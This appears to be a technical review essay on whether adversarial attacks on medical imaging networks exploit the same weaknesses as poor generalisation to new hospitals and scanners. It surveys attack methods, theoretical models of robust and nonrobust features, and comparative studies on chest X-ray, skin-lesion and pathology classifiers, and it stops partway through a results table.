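# Adversarial vulnerability in medical imaging networks: poor generalisation or a separate failure of robustness?

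## Unseen data, shifted data and attacked images

A medical image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a scan and gives a score for each of several conditions. For a chest X-ray, it might give one score for pneumonia and another for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). To build one, developers run thousands of scans with known diagnoses through the network and gradually adjust its weights until the scores agree with the diagnoses.

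Medical imaging networks have two well-known weaknesses. They often do worse on scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. An attacker can also make them give the wrong answer by changing a scan's pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice. Researchers call the altered scan an adversarial example. The two weaknesses may come from the same fault in what the network has learned, or they may be largely unrelated. This matters to hospitals because, if the fault is the same, a network that does well at new sites should also be harder to attack, and work on either problem should help with the other.

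### Four tests of a chest X-ray network

A network's held-out accuracy is the share of scans it classifies correctly among those set aside from the same source as its training scans. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a network to detect pneumothorax. They started with ResNet-50, a standard design already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on scans from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its held-out accuracy was 94.9%.

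That figure needs care, because when a disease is rare, a network can have high accuracy even if it detects the disease poorly. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained a similar network for the same task. Its accuracy was 94%, but its AUC was only 0.61. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased scan above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If 94 scans in every 100 are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" gets 94% accuracy and an AUC of 0.5. Ma's network probably behaved much like that program.

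Accuracy can also be low when the AUC is fair, because AUC depends only on how the network ranks the scans, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set the threshold on their NIH-trained network low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The AUC was 0.750, but the accuracy was 25.5% because the network flagged about three in four healthy scans.

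External validation tests a network on a hospital, scanner or population absent from training. Any systematic difference between the training images and those met in use is a distribution shift. When Zech and colleagues tested their NIH-trained network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695. A network trained on both hospitals together reached 0.931 on held-out scans from the two, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The reason is that the hospital itself predicted pneumonia, which was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking scans by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

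Networks sometimes perform well on external data. In *CheXternal* (2021), none of eight networks trained on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, did significantly worse than radiologists on 420 NIH X-rays. But *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports steep falls in performance when networks trained on one public collection were tested on another, and attributes them mainly to the collections and less to network design.

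The third test uses images from the same hospital but corrupts them. A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or altered contrast, that is not designed to fool the network. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of CheXpert scans. AUC mostly held steady, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold changed, which a clinic would notice even though the AUC would not show it. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that simulated noise had moderate effects on most classification tasks, but electronic noise lowered the AUC by 0.462 in one task that involved recognising edema.

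"Shifted data" covers at least two rather different things, artificially corrupted images and real scans from another machine, and a network's performance on the first may not predict its performance on the second. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia networks on one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on another's. Across 18 trained networks, the performance drop from the best of five simple corruptions correlated only weakly with the change on real scans from the other machine (r = 0.30). The correlation was much stronger for images that a generative model had redrawn in the other scanner's style (r = 0.93). In one direction, the real change of scanner improved performance.

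Finlayson and colleagues attacked their held-out pneumothorax scans with changes they judged imperceptible. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%, AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.000, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. An AUC of zero means that every attacked scan with a pneumothorax scored below every attacked scan without one. A network that could no longer detect the disease would score scans at random, giving an AUC near 0.5. The attack reverses the ranking because it pushes each scan towards the wrong answer for that scan. There is no reason to expect blur or noise to do this.

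Islam and colleagues ran all of these tests except the attack. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, ran all except the corruption test. A full set of four results therefore has to be assembled from different networks. Much of the other evidence comes from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small, standardised medical image datasets, which has a corrupted version called MedMNIST-C. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained an ordinary network on the benchmark's retinal scans. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 82.9% on held-out images, 27.7% on corrupted images and close to zero under a strong suite of attacks.

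### Average error and worst-case error

The difference between the attack and the other tests is easiest to see in symbols. Write x for a scan, y for its correct label and h for the network. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's score moves away from the correct label. For scans from a source D, the ordinary error is an average:

E [ L(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) from D

External validation and corruption leave the formula alone and swap D for some other source of images. An attack changes the formula:

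E [ max L(h(x + δ), y) ], with (x, y) from D and no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here δ is the change to the scan. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel's value may change, often given as a fraction of 255 grey levels, so 1/255 is one grey level. The images within this budget form a "ball" of radius ε around the scan. Robust accuracy is the share of scans for which the network is right on every image in the ball. In practice, researchers can only count the scans on which the attacks they tried failed, so measured robust accuracy may be too high.

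An attacker's budget always allows leaving the scan unchanged, so every held-out error also counts as an error under attack, and robust accuracy can never exceed held-out accuracy on the same scans. The pneumothorax network's 100% error under attack therefore includes the 5.1% of scans it misclassified without any attack. The dispute is over the other 94.9%, which it classified correctly until they were attacked.

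The formulas also show how a network could perform very well on average and very badly in the worst case. The points in each ball where the network fails may be so rare that no real scan, from any hospital, ever matches one. The mathematics does not require them to be that rare, so whether they are is an empirical question.

### How an attack uses the gradient

The ball contains too many images to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training also uses gradients, but to lower the loss by adjusting the weights for a fixed scan, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the scan to raise the loss.

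The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction does harm:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. An X-ray at the common size of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels. If each had the same small influence on the loss, random brightening and darkening would mostly cancel out, typically leaving the effect of about 224 pixels, the square root of the total. FGSM chooses each change to increase the loss, so the effects of all 50,176 add up to 224 times as much from changes of the same size. Real networks are less uniform than this, but the contrast with noise also appears in experiments. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, gave three skin-lesion networks noisy images that were as similar to the originals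 as the attacked ones were, and the noise did less harm to all three.

FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original scan, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures it afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget. With ε at 1/255, FGSM reduced the accuracy of their chest X-ray network to 1.9% and PGD reduced it to 0%. The gap was wider at 0.3/255, where accuracy was 16.3% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD.

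Both formulas need the network's weights. An attack computed with full access to the target is called a white-box attack, and the 0% accuracy for Finlayson's network comes from one. A hospital will not normally hand over its weights, but an attacker can train a separate network, attack that, and use the resulting images on the real target. This is called a transfer attack. Finlayson and colleagues tried it with an independently trained network of the same design. The target's accuracy was 15.1% on chest X-rays, so most of the attack's effect transferred, and 37.9% on skin photographs. Defences have since improved, but *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still describes chest X-ray classifiers as consistently vulnerable, with some weakness remaining even after adversarial training, in which the network trains on new attacked images generated as it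 learns.

### Two meanings of "generalisation"

Much of the confusion here comes from different uses of the word "generalizability". Paschali and colleagues use it for accuracy on clean held-out images, and treat robustness as something that can differ from it. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, use it for performance on data such as scans from different populations or protocols, and call it closely interrelated with robustness. The two papers seem to disagree, but they may be discussing different tests.

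Zech and colleagues distinguish overfitting from failure on scans from other hospitals. A network that has memorised its training scans will do badly on held-out scans, and developers guard against that by stopping training early. The study's pneumonia networks did well on held-out scans, but some still failed on scans from other hospitals. So even if held-out accuracy does not predict resistance to attack, accuracy on scans from other hospitals might. Studies often switch between these two senses of generalisation, so it is worth checking where the test images came from.

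### Three candidate answers

Poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability may be the same failure. The network may have learned patterns that happen to work on the training source, and an attacked scan would then be another new scan on which they stop working. This explanation depends largely on whether the attacked scan is still plausible, meaning that it lies near the data manifold, the small part of the space of all possible images where real images lie.

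Poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability could instead be separate failures. A network could rely on valid signs of disease, do well at every hospital, and still change its output far too much in response to tiny changes in the pixels.

The remaining possibility is that the two failures share some causes but not others. Zech's metal token is large and bright, so a change of one or two grey levels will not erase it, but a network that relies on it may still fail at a new hospital. A faint texture that accompanied the disease everywhere would be useful at every hospital but easy to erase. A faint grain left by one hospital's image processing would be both easy to erase and unreliable at other hospitals. Patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse are called nonrobust features. On this view, the overlap between the two failures depends on how many of these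 features are also specific to the training source.

The candidates make different predictions:

| Observation | One failure | Separate failures | Some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare networks with equal held-out accuracy | Those better at new hospitals also resist attack better | No relation | A loose relation that varies with the kind of shift |
| Train a network to resist attack | External accuracy rises with robust accuracy | External accuracy stays put or falls | Gains on some shifts and datasets, none on others |
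| Train on more hospitals, without attacks | Robust accuracy rises too | Robust accuracy barely moves | A partial rise at most |

The first comparison is possible because of underspecification, in which, as Stammel and colleagues describe it, training can yield many networks that perform equally on held-out data but differently elsewhere. The attack budget has to be small enough to leave some networks above 0% accuracy, because if they all fall to 0%, the lack of a correlation means nothing. A correlation alone would not settle much, since a better training set might improve both generalisation and robustness by separate routes. Experiments that deliberately change the training are stronger evidence, provided they report external results as well as held-out ones.

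"Some shared causes" is also the easiest answer to defend after the fact, because almost any mixed result fits it. To be useful, it should specify which shifts go with vulnerability to attack and which do not. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) offers a small hint of such a pattern. It compares chest X-ray classifiers built on four pretrained networks, using attacks that need only the target's outputs. The classifier pretrained on everyday photographs fell from an AUC of 0.65 to 0.54 under heavy noise and 0.53 under the stronger attack, but lost little when the brightness or contrast changed. The other three were barely affected by the noise or the attacks and lost more to changes in brightness and contrast. The classifiers were poor to begin with, at 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images, and the test used only 1,000 scans, so this is only a pattern to look for in better data.

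## Theory: when an adversarial error is a generalisation error

A network's errors under attack include those it would make anyway and those that only the attack produces. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give the two parts names:

error under attack = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error rate on unmodified held-out images. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to push them across. More training data usually reduces natural error, but theorists disagree about whether it should also reduce boundary error. An invented dataset with simple numbers makes much of this disagreement easier to follow.

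### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of invented datasets in which very high accuracy guarantees vulnerability. In the version used here, each "scan" has 10,001 measurements and a label y, which is +1 (diseased) or −1 (healthy) with equal chance. The first measurement is a strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 10,000 are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

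One weak feature barely predicts the label, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03y but divides the standard deviation by 100 (the square root of 10,000), to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 1. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, so the mean of the average goes from 0.03y to −0.03y while its standard deviation stays at 0.01. Accuracy falls from 99.865% to about 0.13%. If each weak feature instead moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes mostly cancel and accuracy falls only to 99.863%.

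None of this is overfitting. The classifier gives every weak feature the same weight, which is the right way to combine them, and it does as well on new cases as on old ones. No amount of data would help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against an attacker with this budget, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.87% can have at most about 2.6%. The way out is to give up some accuracy. A classifier that reads only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, attacked or not, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

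Ordinary training does not produce that classifier. If the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of 0.04y, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier trained on unlimited data is more than 99% accurate on unaltered inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training produces the 95% classifier. On real images, they found that adversarial training could improve held-out accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were many.

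### Robust and nonrobust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turn the contrast between strong and weak features into definitions. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

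E [ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, with no pixel of δ larger than ε

A nonrobust feature passes the first test but scores below zero on the second. The strong feature scores 0.90 on the first test and 0.84 on the second, while the rescaled average of the weak features scores about 0.95 and −0.95. The average is the more useful feature when there is no attack, so training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage its use. Whether a feature is nonrobust also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can change each measurement by only 0.02, the average remains robustly useful and its classifier is still right 84% of the time. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images contain such features.

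Both definitions average over a particular source of images, so a feature can lose its usefulness at a new hospital without becoming easier to perturb. If the weak features have a mean of zero there whatever the diagnosis, the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. It fails both at the new hospital and under attack because it relies on the weak features. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.03 instead of 0.06 moves the mean to zero and so reproduces the new hospital's data.

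The link does not hold if the strong feature is the one that fails, as Zech's metal token might if a new hospital placed it differently. The table compares both cases and adds a classifier that combines all the features optimally for the original hospital.

| Test | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 99.87% | 95% | 99.95% |
| Random changes of 0.06 | 99.86% | 95% | 99.95% |
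| Attack with a budget of 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% | 0.6% |
| New hospital, weak features uninformative | 50% | 95% | 67% |
| New hospital, strong feature uninformative | 99.87% | 50% | 99.7% |

The classifier that resists attack is the best choice at one new hospital and the worst at the other. We would expect this kind of result in practice if adversarial vulnerability and poor generalisation share some causes. A single external validation result is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will respond to attacks, unless we know which features changed between the hospitals.

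### Attacks that leave the data manifold

In the worked example, the weak features could take any combination of values, though some combinations were very unlikely. Images are different, because most arrangements of pixels look like static and lie off the data manifold of real images. A network learns from its training images how to behave on the manifold, but learns little about how to behave elsewhere.

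In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied errors on and off the manifold using four sets of small images, none of them medical. Three were EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the networks classified as male or female). They made the fourth, FONTS, by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and randomly moving, slanting, resizing and rotating them. Because their program generated every image, they knew the set's manifold exactly.

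They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each dataset size, to vary how well the networks generalised. Their main attack was a version of PGD with 40 steps and five random starting points, which they ran on 1,000 test images. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 76 grey levels, whereas one grey level was enough to bring Ma's chest X-ray network to 0%. They measured the attack's success rate only on images the network had classified correctly, so natural errors did not inflate it.

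They first checked where the attacked images lay relative to the manifold. For each attacked letter in FONTS, they searched for the closest image their program could have produced from the same letter and typeface. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the letter nearly straight off the manifold. For EMNIST, they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, and the result was similar.

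A well-trained network has near-zero loss on a real image and on nearby real images, so moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The gradient must therefore be roughly perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it should leave the manifold.

Next, they built attacks that had to stay on the manifold. These use a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The attacker changes the code and leaves the decoder to draw the result:

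x′ = dec(z + ζ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

Here z is the code for the original image and ζ is the change to it. In FONTS, the code describes the letter's position, slant, size and rotation, so the attack searches for an awkward but legitimate way to draw the same letter. For the other datasets, a separate generative model was trained on each class, so that an altered 8 would still be an 8. The attacks made changes a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Successful attacks of this kind were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

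As the training sets grew, test error fell and so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images matched real ones less well. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with more data, except in networks trained adversarially. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, while resistance to ordinary attacks is largely independent of generalisation.

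The first part of that conclusion is partly true by definition. If an image is on the manifold, the data source could have produced it, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error that the test set happened to miss. But the two error rates need not be similar. In the worked example, only 0.13% of new cases are errors, yet nearly every case has an error within the attacker's reach. The correlation between the rates is therefore an empirical finding about these datasets.

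The second part depends on the ordinary attack leaving room for robustness to improve. With a budget of 76 grey levels, the attack might succeed against any network, and more data would then make no visible difference. This happened with some of the simpler networks, where the success rate stayed near 100% throughout. But Stutz and colleagues also tried weaker attacks, including transfer attacks whose success rate was sometimes below 10%. The results were noisier, but on FONTS and EMNIST they still found no relation between test error and resistance to ordinary attacks.

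In this study, "generalisation" means accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images. A scan from a new hospital is a real image, but its grain or contrast may put it off the manifold of the original hospital's scans. Training on more scans from the original hospital might then improve accuracy at the new hospital as little as it improves resistance to attack. The study didn't test this, or whether networks that are accurate on scans from a new hospital also resist attacks.

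### Why robustness can take more data

In Stutz's experiments on FONTS, networks trained adversarially needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary ones to reach the same held-out accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that robustness itself can require a far larger increase in data.

Their invented dataset has two classes, which form overlapping clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. With a suitable amount of noise, a single training example is enough to reach 99% accuracy. Good accuracy under attack requires a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to

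ε² · √d

where d is the number of measurements. For a 224 × 224 scan, √d is 224. The result holds for every learning algorithm, so a cleverer network cannot avoid it, although prior knowledge about θ might.

To see why, suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, with a class centre of +1 or −1 at each pixel and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier estimates the centre by averaging its training examples, after flipping the sign of those from the negative class, and uses this estimate as its weights. With only one example, the estimate is mostly noise at any given pixel. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the evidence from all 10,000 pixels of a new case, so accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can exploit every weight that noise has made too large, and accuracy falls almost to zero. If the classifier averages ten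 examples instead, the noise in its estimate drops by about two-thirds, and accuracy under the same attack is about 99.6%.

In this case, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and training on more data produces it. The vulnerability is therefore a failure to generalise, but in a stricter sense than held-out accuracy measures.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained network classified its training images correctly even under attack. On test images it was 87% accurate without an attack and 47% accurate with one. The gap was small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where accuracy under attack was around 90%. Most pixels in those images are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding. This wouldn't work on X-rays, which depend on intermediate greys.

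The same theory covers some distribution shifts. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, which the attacker applies to every new case in that class, and the classifier then gets about half of them wrong on average. If the class centres moved by that amount between training and use, the classifier would do no better than chance, even without an attacker. This is a good argument for a shared cause, since a shortage of data leaves the classifier vulnerable to both attacks and shifts. But the proof concerns the worst possible shift of a given size, and there is no reason to expect a new scanner to produce that shift.

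In Schmidt's clouds, averaging more data makes the classifier robust without training on attacked examples. Stutz found no such benefit on images. The manifold probably explains the difference. The clouds spread in every direction, so each new example helps correct the classifier in all of them. New images from the same source stay on the manifold, so they provide little information about the directions that ordinary attacks use.

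### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

A classifier can be both accurate and robust on Schmidt's dataset, but not on Tsipras's. Researchers have argued over which dataset is the better guide to real images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and found that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate networks. Stutz and colleagues reply that the comparison mixes different network designs. When they kept the design fixed, adding data improved accuracy without reducing robustness.

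They also object to Tsipras's dataset itself, because the attacker may be changing the true label. In their definition, an altered image x′ counts as an adversarial example only if the network misclassifies it and the original label y is still the most probable one:

p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′), for every other label y′

They illustrate the objection with a single weak feature and a case in which the strong feature is already wrong. The worked example tests the more common case, in which the strong feature is right. The strong feature then favours the correct label by 19 to 1, and the weak features, at their typical values, favour it by about 66 million to 1. After a shift of 0.06, the weak features favour the opposite label by the same odds, and the strong feature reduces the combined odds only to about 3.5 million to 1. Anyone who knew how the dataset was made, and saw only the altered numbers,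 would choose the opposite label. The same is true of 99.4% of attacked cases, so the objection holds for this attack.

A smaller attack can fool the averaging classifier without changing which label is more likely. Suppose the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.032, which moves a typical average from 0.03 to −0.002. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, but the weak features favour that answer by only 3.3 to 1. The strong feature outweighs them, so the original label remains more likely by 5.7 to 1. This kind of attack is possible in about 95% of cases, so the averaging classifier is vulnerable even by Stutz's definition.

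The best combination of features is not vulnerable by that definition, because it always picks the most probable label. Its accuracy is 99.95%, only 0.08 percentage points higher than the averaging classifier's. Two networks could easily differ by that much on a test set without anyone thinking it important.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove a more general version of this result. They count an attack only if a reference classifier, such as a human expert, would give the altered image the same label as the original. There is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, but there can be one if it is less accurate. A radiologist who could see only the strong feature would be a less accurate reference, being right 95% of the time when 99.95% is possible.

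Stutz's definition seems wrong for medical images. A patient with a pneumothorax still has it after someone alters the file. Calculating the most probable label assumes that the scan came from the usual source, which is no longer true. Stutz and colleagues accept that their argument depends on the definition. If the original diagnosis remains the correct answer, Tsipras's limit applies fully to the worked example.

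Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real datasets do not resemble the worked example. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label, taking the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, while attacks typically use a budget of 0.031. Results were similar for three other datasets, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. If the classes are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class will label every image correctly, even after any change within the budget. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists in principle. This argument doesn't apply to the worked example, because its classes overlap.

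This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any two photographs differ a lot at some pixel, so the distances would probably be large even if the labels were random. The proof also assumes that the classifier is built with full information about where every possible image of each class lies, which no training set can provide. Medical classes may also be harder to separate. Researchers have studied this using label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be while having different labels.

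The trade-off also depends on how one measures the size of a change. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives a trade-off for models that predict a number, and it persists whatever the algorithm or the amount of data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that, for the models it analyses, the trade-off disappears when the limit is on the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. In the worked example, an attacker limited to a total length of 2 can put it all into the strong feature, which was robust under the earlier kind of limit, and flip it. This reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0%. Spreading the same length over the weak features moves their average by only 0.02 and leaves the classifier that uses them with 84% accuracy.

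### What later theory adds

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, combine Tsipras's easily erased feature with Schmidt's shortage of data. Each case in their invented dataset has a row of random +1s and −1s and one very faint feature. The faint feature always reveals the label. The row also determines the label, but through an arbitrary rule that can only be learned from examples of every possible row. For a training set of 1,000 examples, their construction has 65,536 possible rows. A classifier that uses the faint feature is always right until someone erases it. A robust classifier has to rely on the rows, but the training set contains at most about 1.5% of them, and the classifier can do little better than chance on the rest. Its accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

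Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in real photographs. Some patterns in CIFAR-10 account for very little of the variation between images, so a small perturbation can overwrite them, but a network given only those patterns can still classify the images well. More training data reliably improved robust performance on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. This doesn't contradict Stutz, because their networks were built to be robust, and his flat results came from ordinary training. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

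*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) splits adversarial risk into the risk from changes along the manifold and the risk from changes at right angles to it, then uses the two to bound the total from above and below. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, adds a distinction between whether weak points exist and whether a given attack can reach them.

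Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space off the manifold a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, altered it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class varied in about 10 or 20 directions, depending on the method, while the images that the network accepted varied in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to enter it.

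Starting from noise probably raises the estimate, because a network that accepts barely altered noise will produce samples as varied as the noise itself. But the estimate still differed between networks, and across 18 of them, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This fits Stutz's account, in which a network can classify real images well while its behaviour on other inputs is almost unconstrained.

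Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit nonrobust features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. A nonrobust feature may stop working at a new hospital, so it could cause both adversarial errors and errors on that hospital's patients, whereas a blind spot specific to one network is no reason to expect errors on new patients.

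Transfer attacks can partly test for blind spots, since a perturbation that exploits one network's blind spot should not usually fool another network. Most of the effect of Finlayson's attack on chest X-rays transferred, so it probably did not come from such blind spots. It could have come from useful but fragile features, as in Tsipras's example, or from a shortage of data, as in Schmidt's. In Schmidt's clouds, a single perturbation can make every classifier trained on the same examples misclassify many new cases.

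## Networks with similar test accuracy compared under attack

In theory, two networks can be equally accurate on held-out scans but perform very differently under attack. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers train several networks on the same images, compare their held-out accuracy and then attack them all. If held-out accuracy and robustness were the same property, networks with similar held-out accuracy should also perform about equally well under attack.

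### Three networks for skin lesions

Paschali and colleagues brought this comparison to medical imaging in 2018. They used Dermofit, a set of 1,300 skin-lesion images in ten diagnostic classes, and split it by patient, with half for training and half for testing. They took three networks already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on the lesion images. Two of the networks, InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, have more than 100 layers each, and the third, MobileNet, is much smaller.

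The researchers made attacked images with three methods: FGSM; DeepFool, which pushes an image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary; and the saliency map attack, which changes only the pixels that most affect the output. They ran each method as a transfer attack, using independently trained networks of all three designs to make the images, and tested every network on all nine resulting sets. They also tested the networks on images with a matched amount of random noise.

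| Network | Clean accuracy | With noise | Attacked (average) | Loss under attack (points) | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 6.9 | 9.7% |
| InceptionV4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 17.7 | 21.9% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% | 23.6 | 29.5% |

Paschali and colleagues stress that InceptionV3, the least accurate network on clean images, lost the least accuracy under attack. But its accuracy had less room to fall, and it finished only 0.8 points ahead of InceptionV4. With about 650 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 1.9 points, so that gap is too small to show which network is more accurate under attack. InceptionV4's ten-point lead on clean images did disappear, however.

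InceptionV4 and MobileNet make a better comparison, because they were one point apart on clean images and 6.9 points apart under attack. The 6.9-point gap is about two and a half times its sampling error. Almost all of it came from FGSM, under which InceptionV4 averaged 43.0% and MobileNet 27.4%. Under the other two methods, they were within three points of each other.

InceptionV4 led MobileNet by 11.4 points on noisy images, a larger lead than on attacked images. MobileNet lost a further 8.3 points between noisy and attacked images, and InceptionV4 lost a further 12.8. MobileNet seems sensitive to small changes of any kind, so its low score under attack may have little to do with attacks in particular.

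The gap was wider in brain segmentation, where a network labels each point of an MRI scan with the structure it belongs to. Two designs, U-Net and DenseNet, performed almost equally well on clean scans, with Dice scores of 0.862 and 0.861 (1 is perfect overlap with the correct labels), but scored 0.453 and 0.667 under attack.

The lesion images all came from one library, so the results are no guide to how the three networks would do at another hospital.

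### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The three lesion classifiers are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using all the others. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs on pathology slides (microscope images of stained tissue) in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*.

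One task was to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, and the other was to distinguish two subtypes of stomach cancer. The training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and covered 897 patients with kidney cancer and 191 with stomach cancer. The test slides came from 249 kidney patients in Aachen and 249 stomach patients in Bern. Each design was trained five times.

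The two networks performed similarly on unaltered slides. ResNet-50, the convolutional network, had an average AUC of 0.960 for kidney cancer and 0.782 for stomach cancer, and the transformer had 0.958 and 0.768. The researchers then ran white-box PGD attacks with three very small limits on the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest limit is about 0.4 of a grey level.

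| PGD budget | ResNet-50, kidney AUC | Vision transformer, kidney AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

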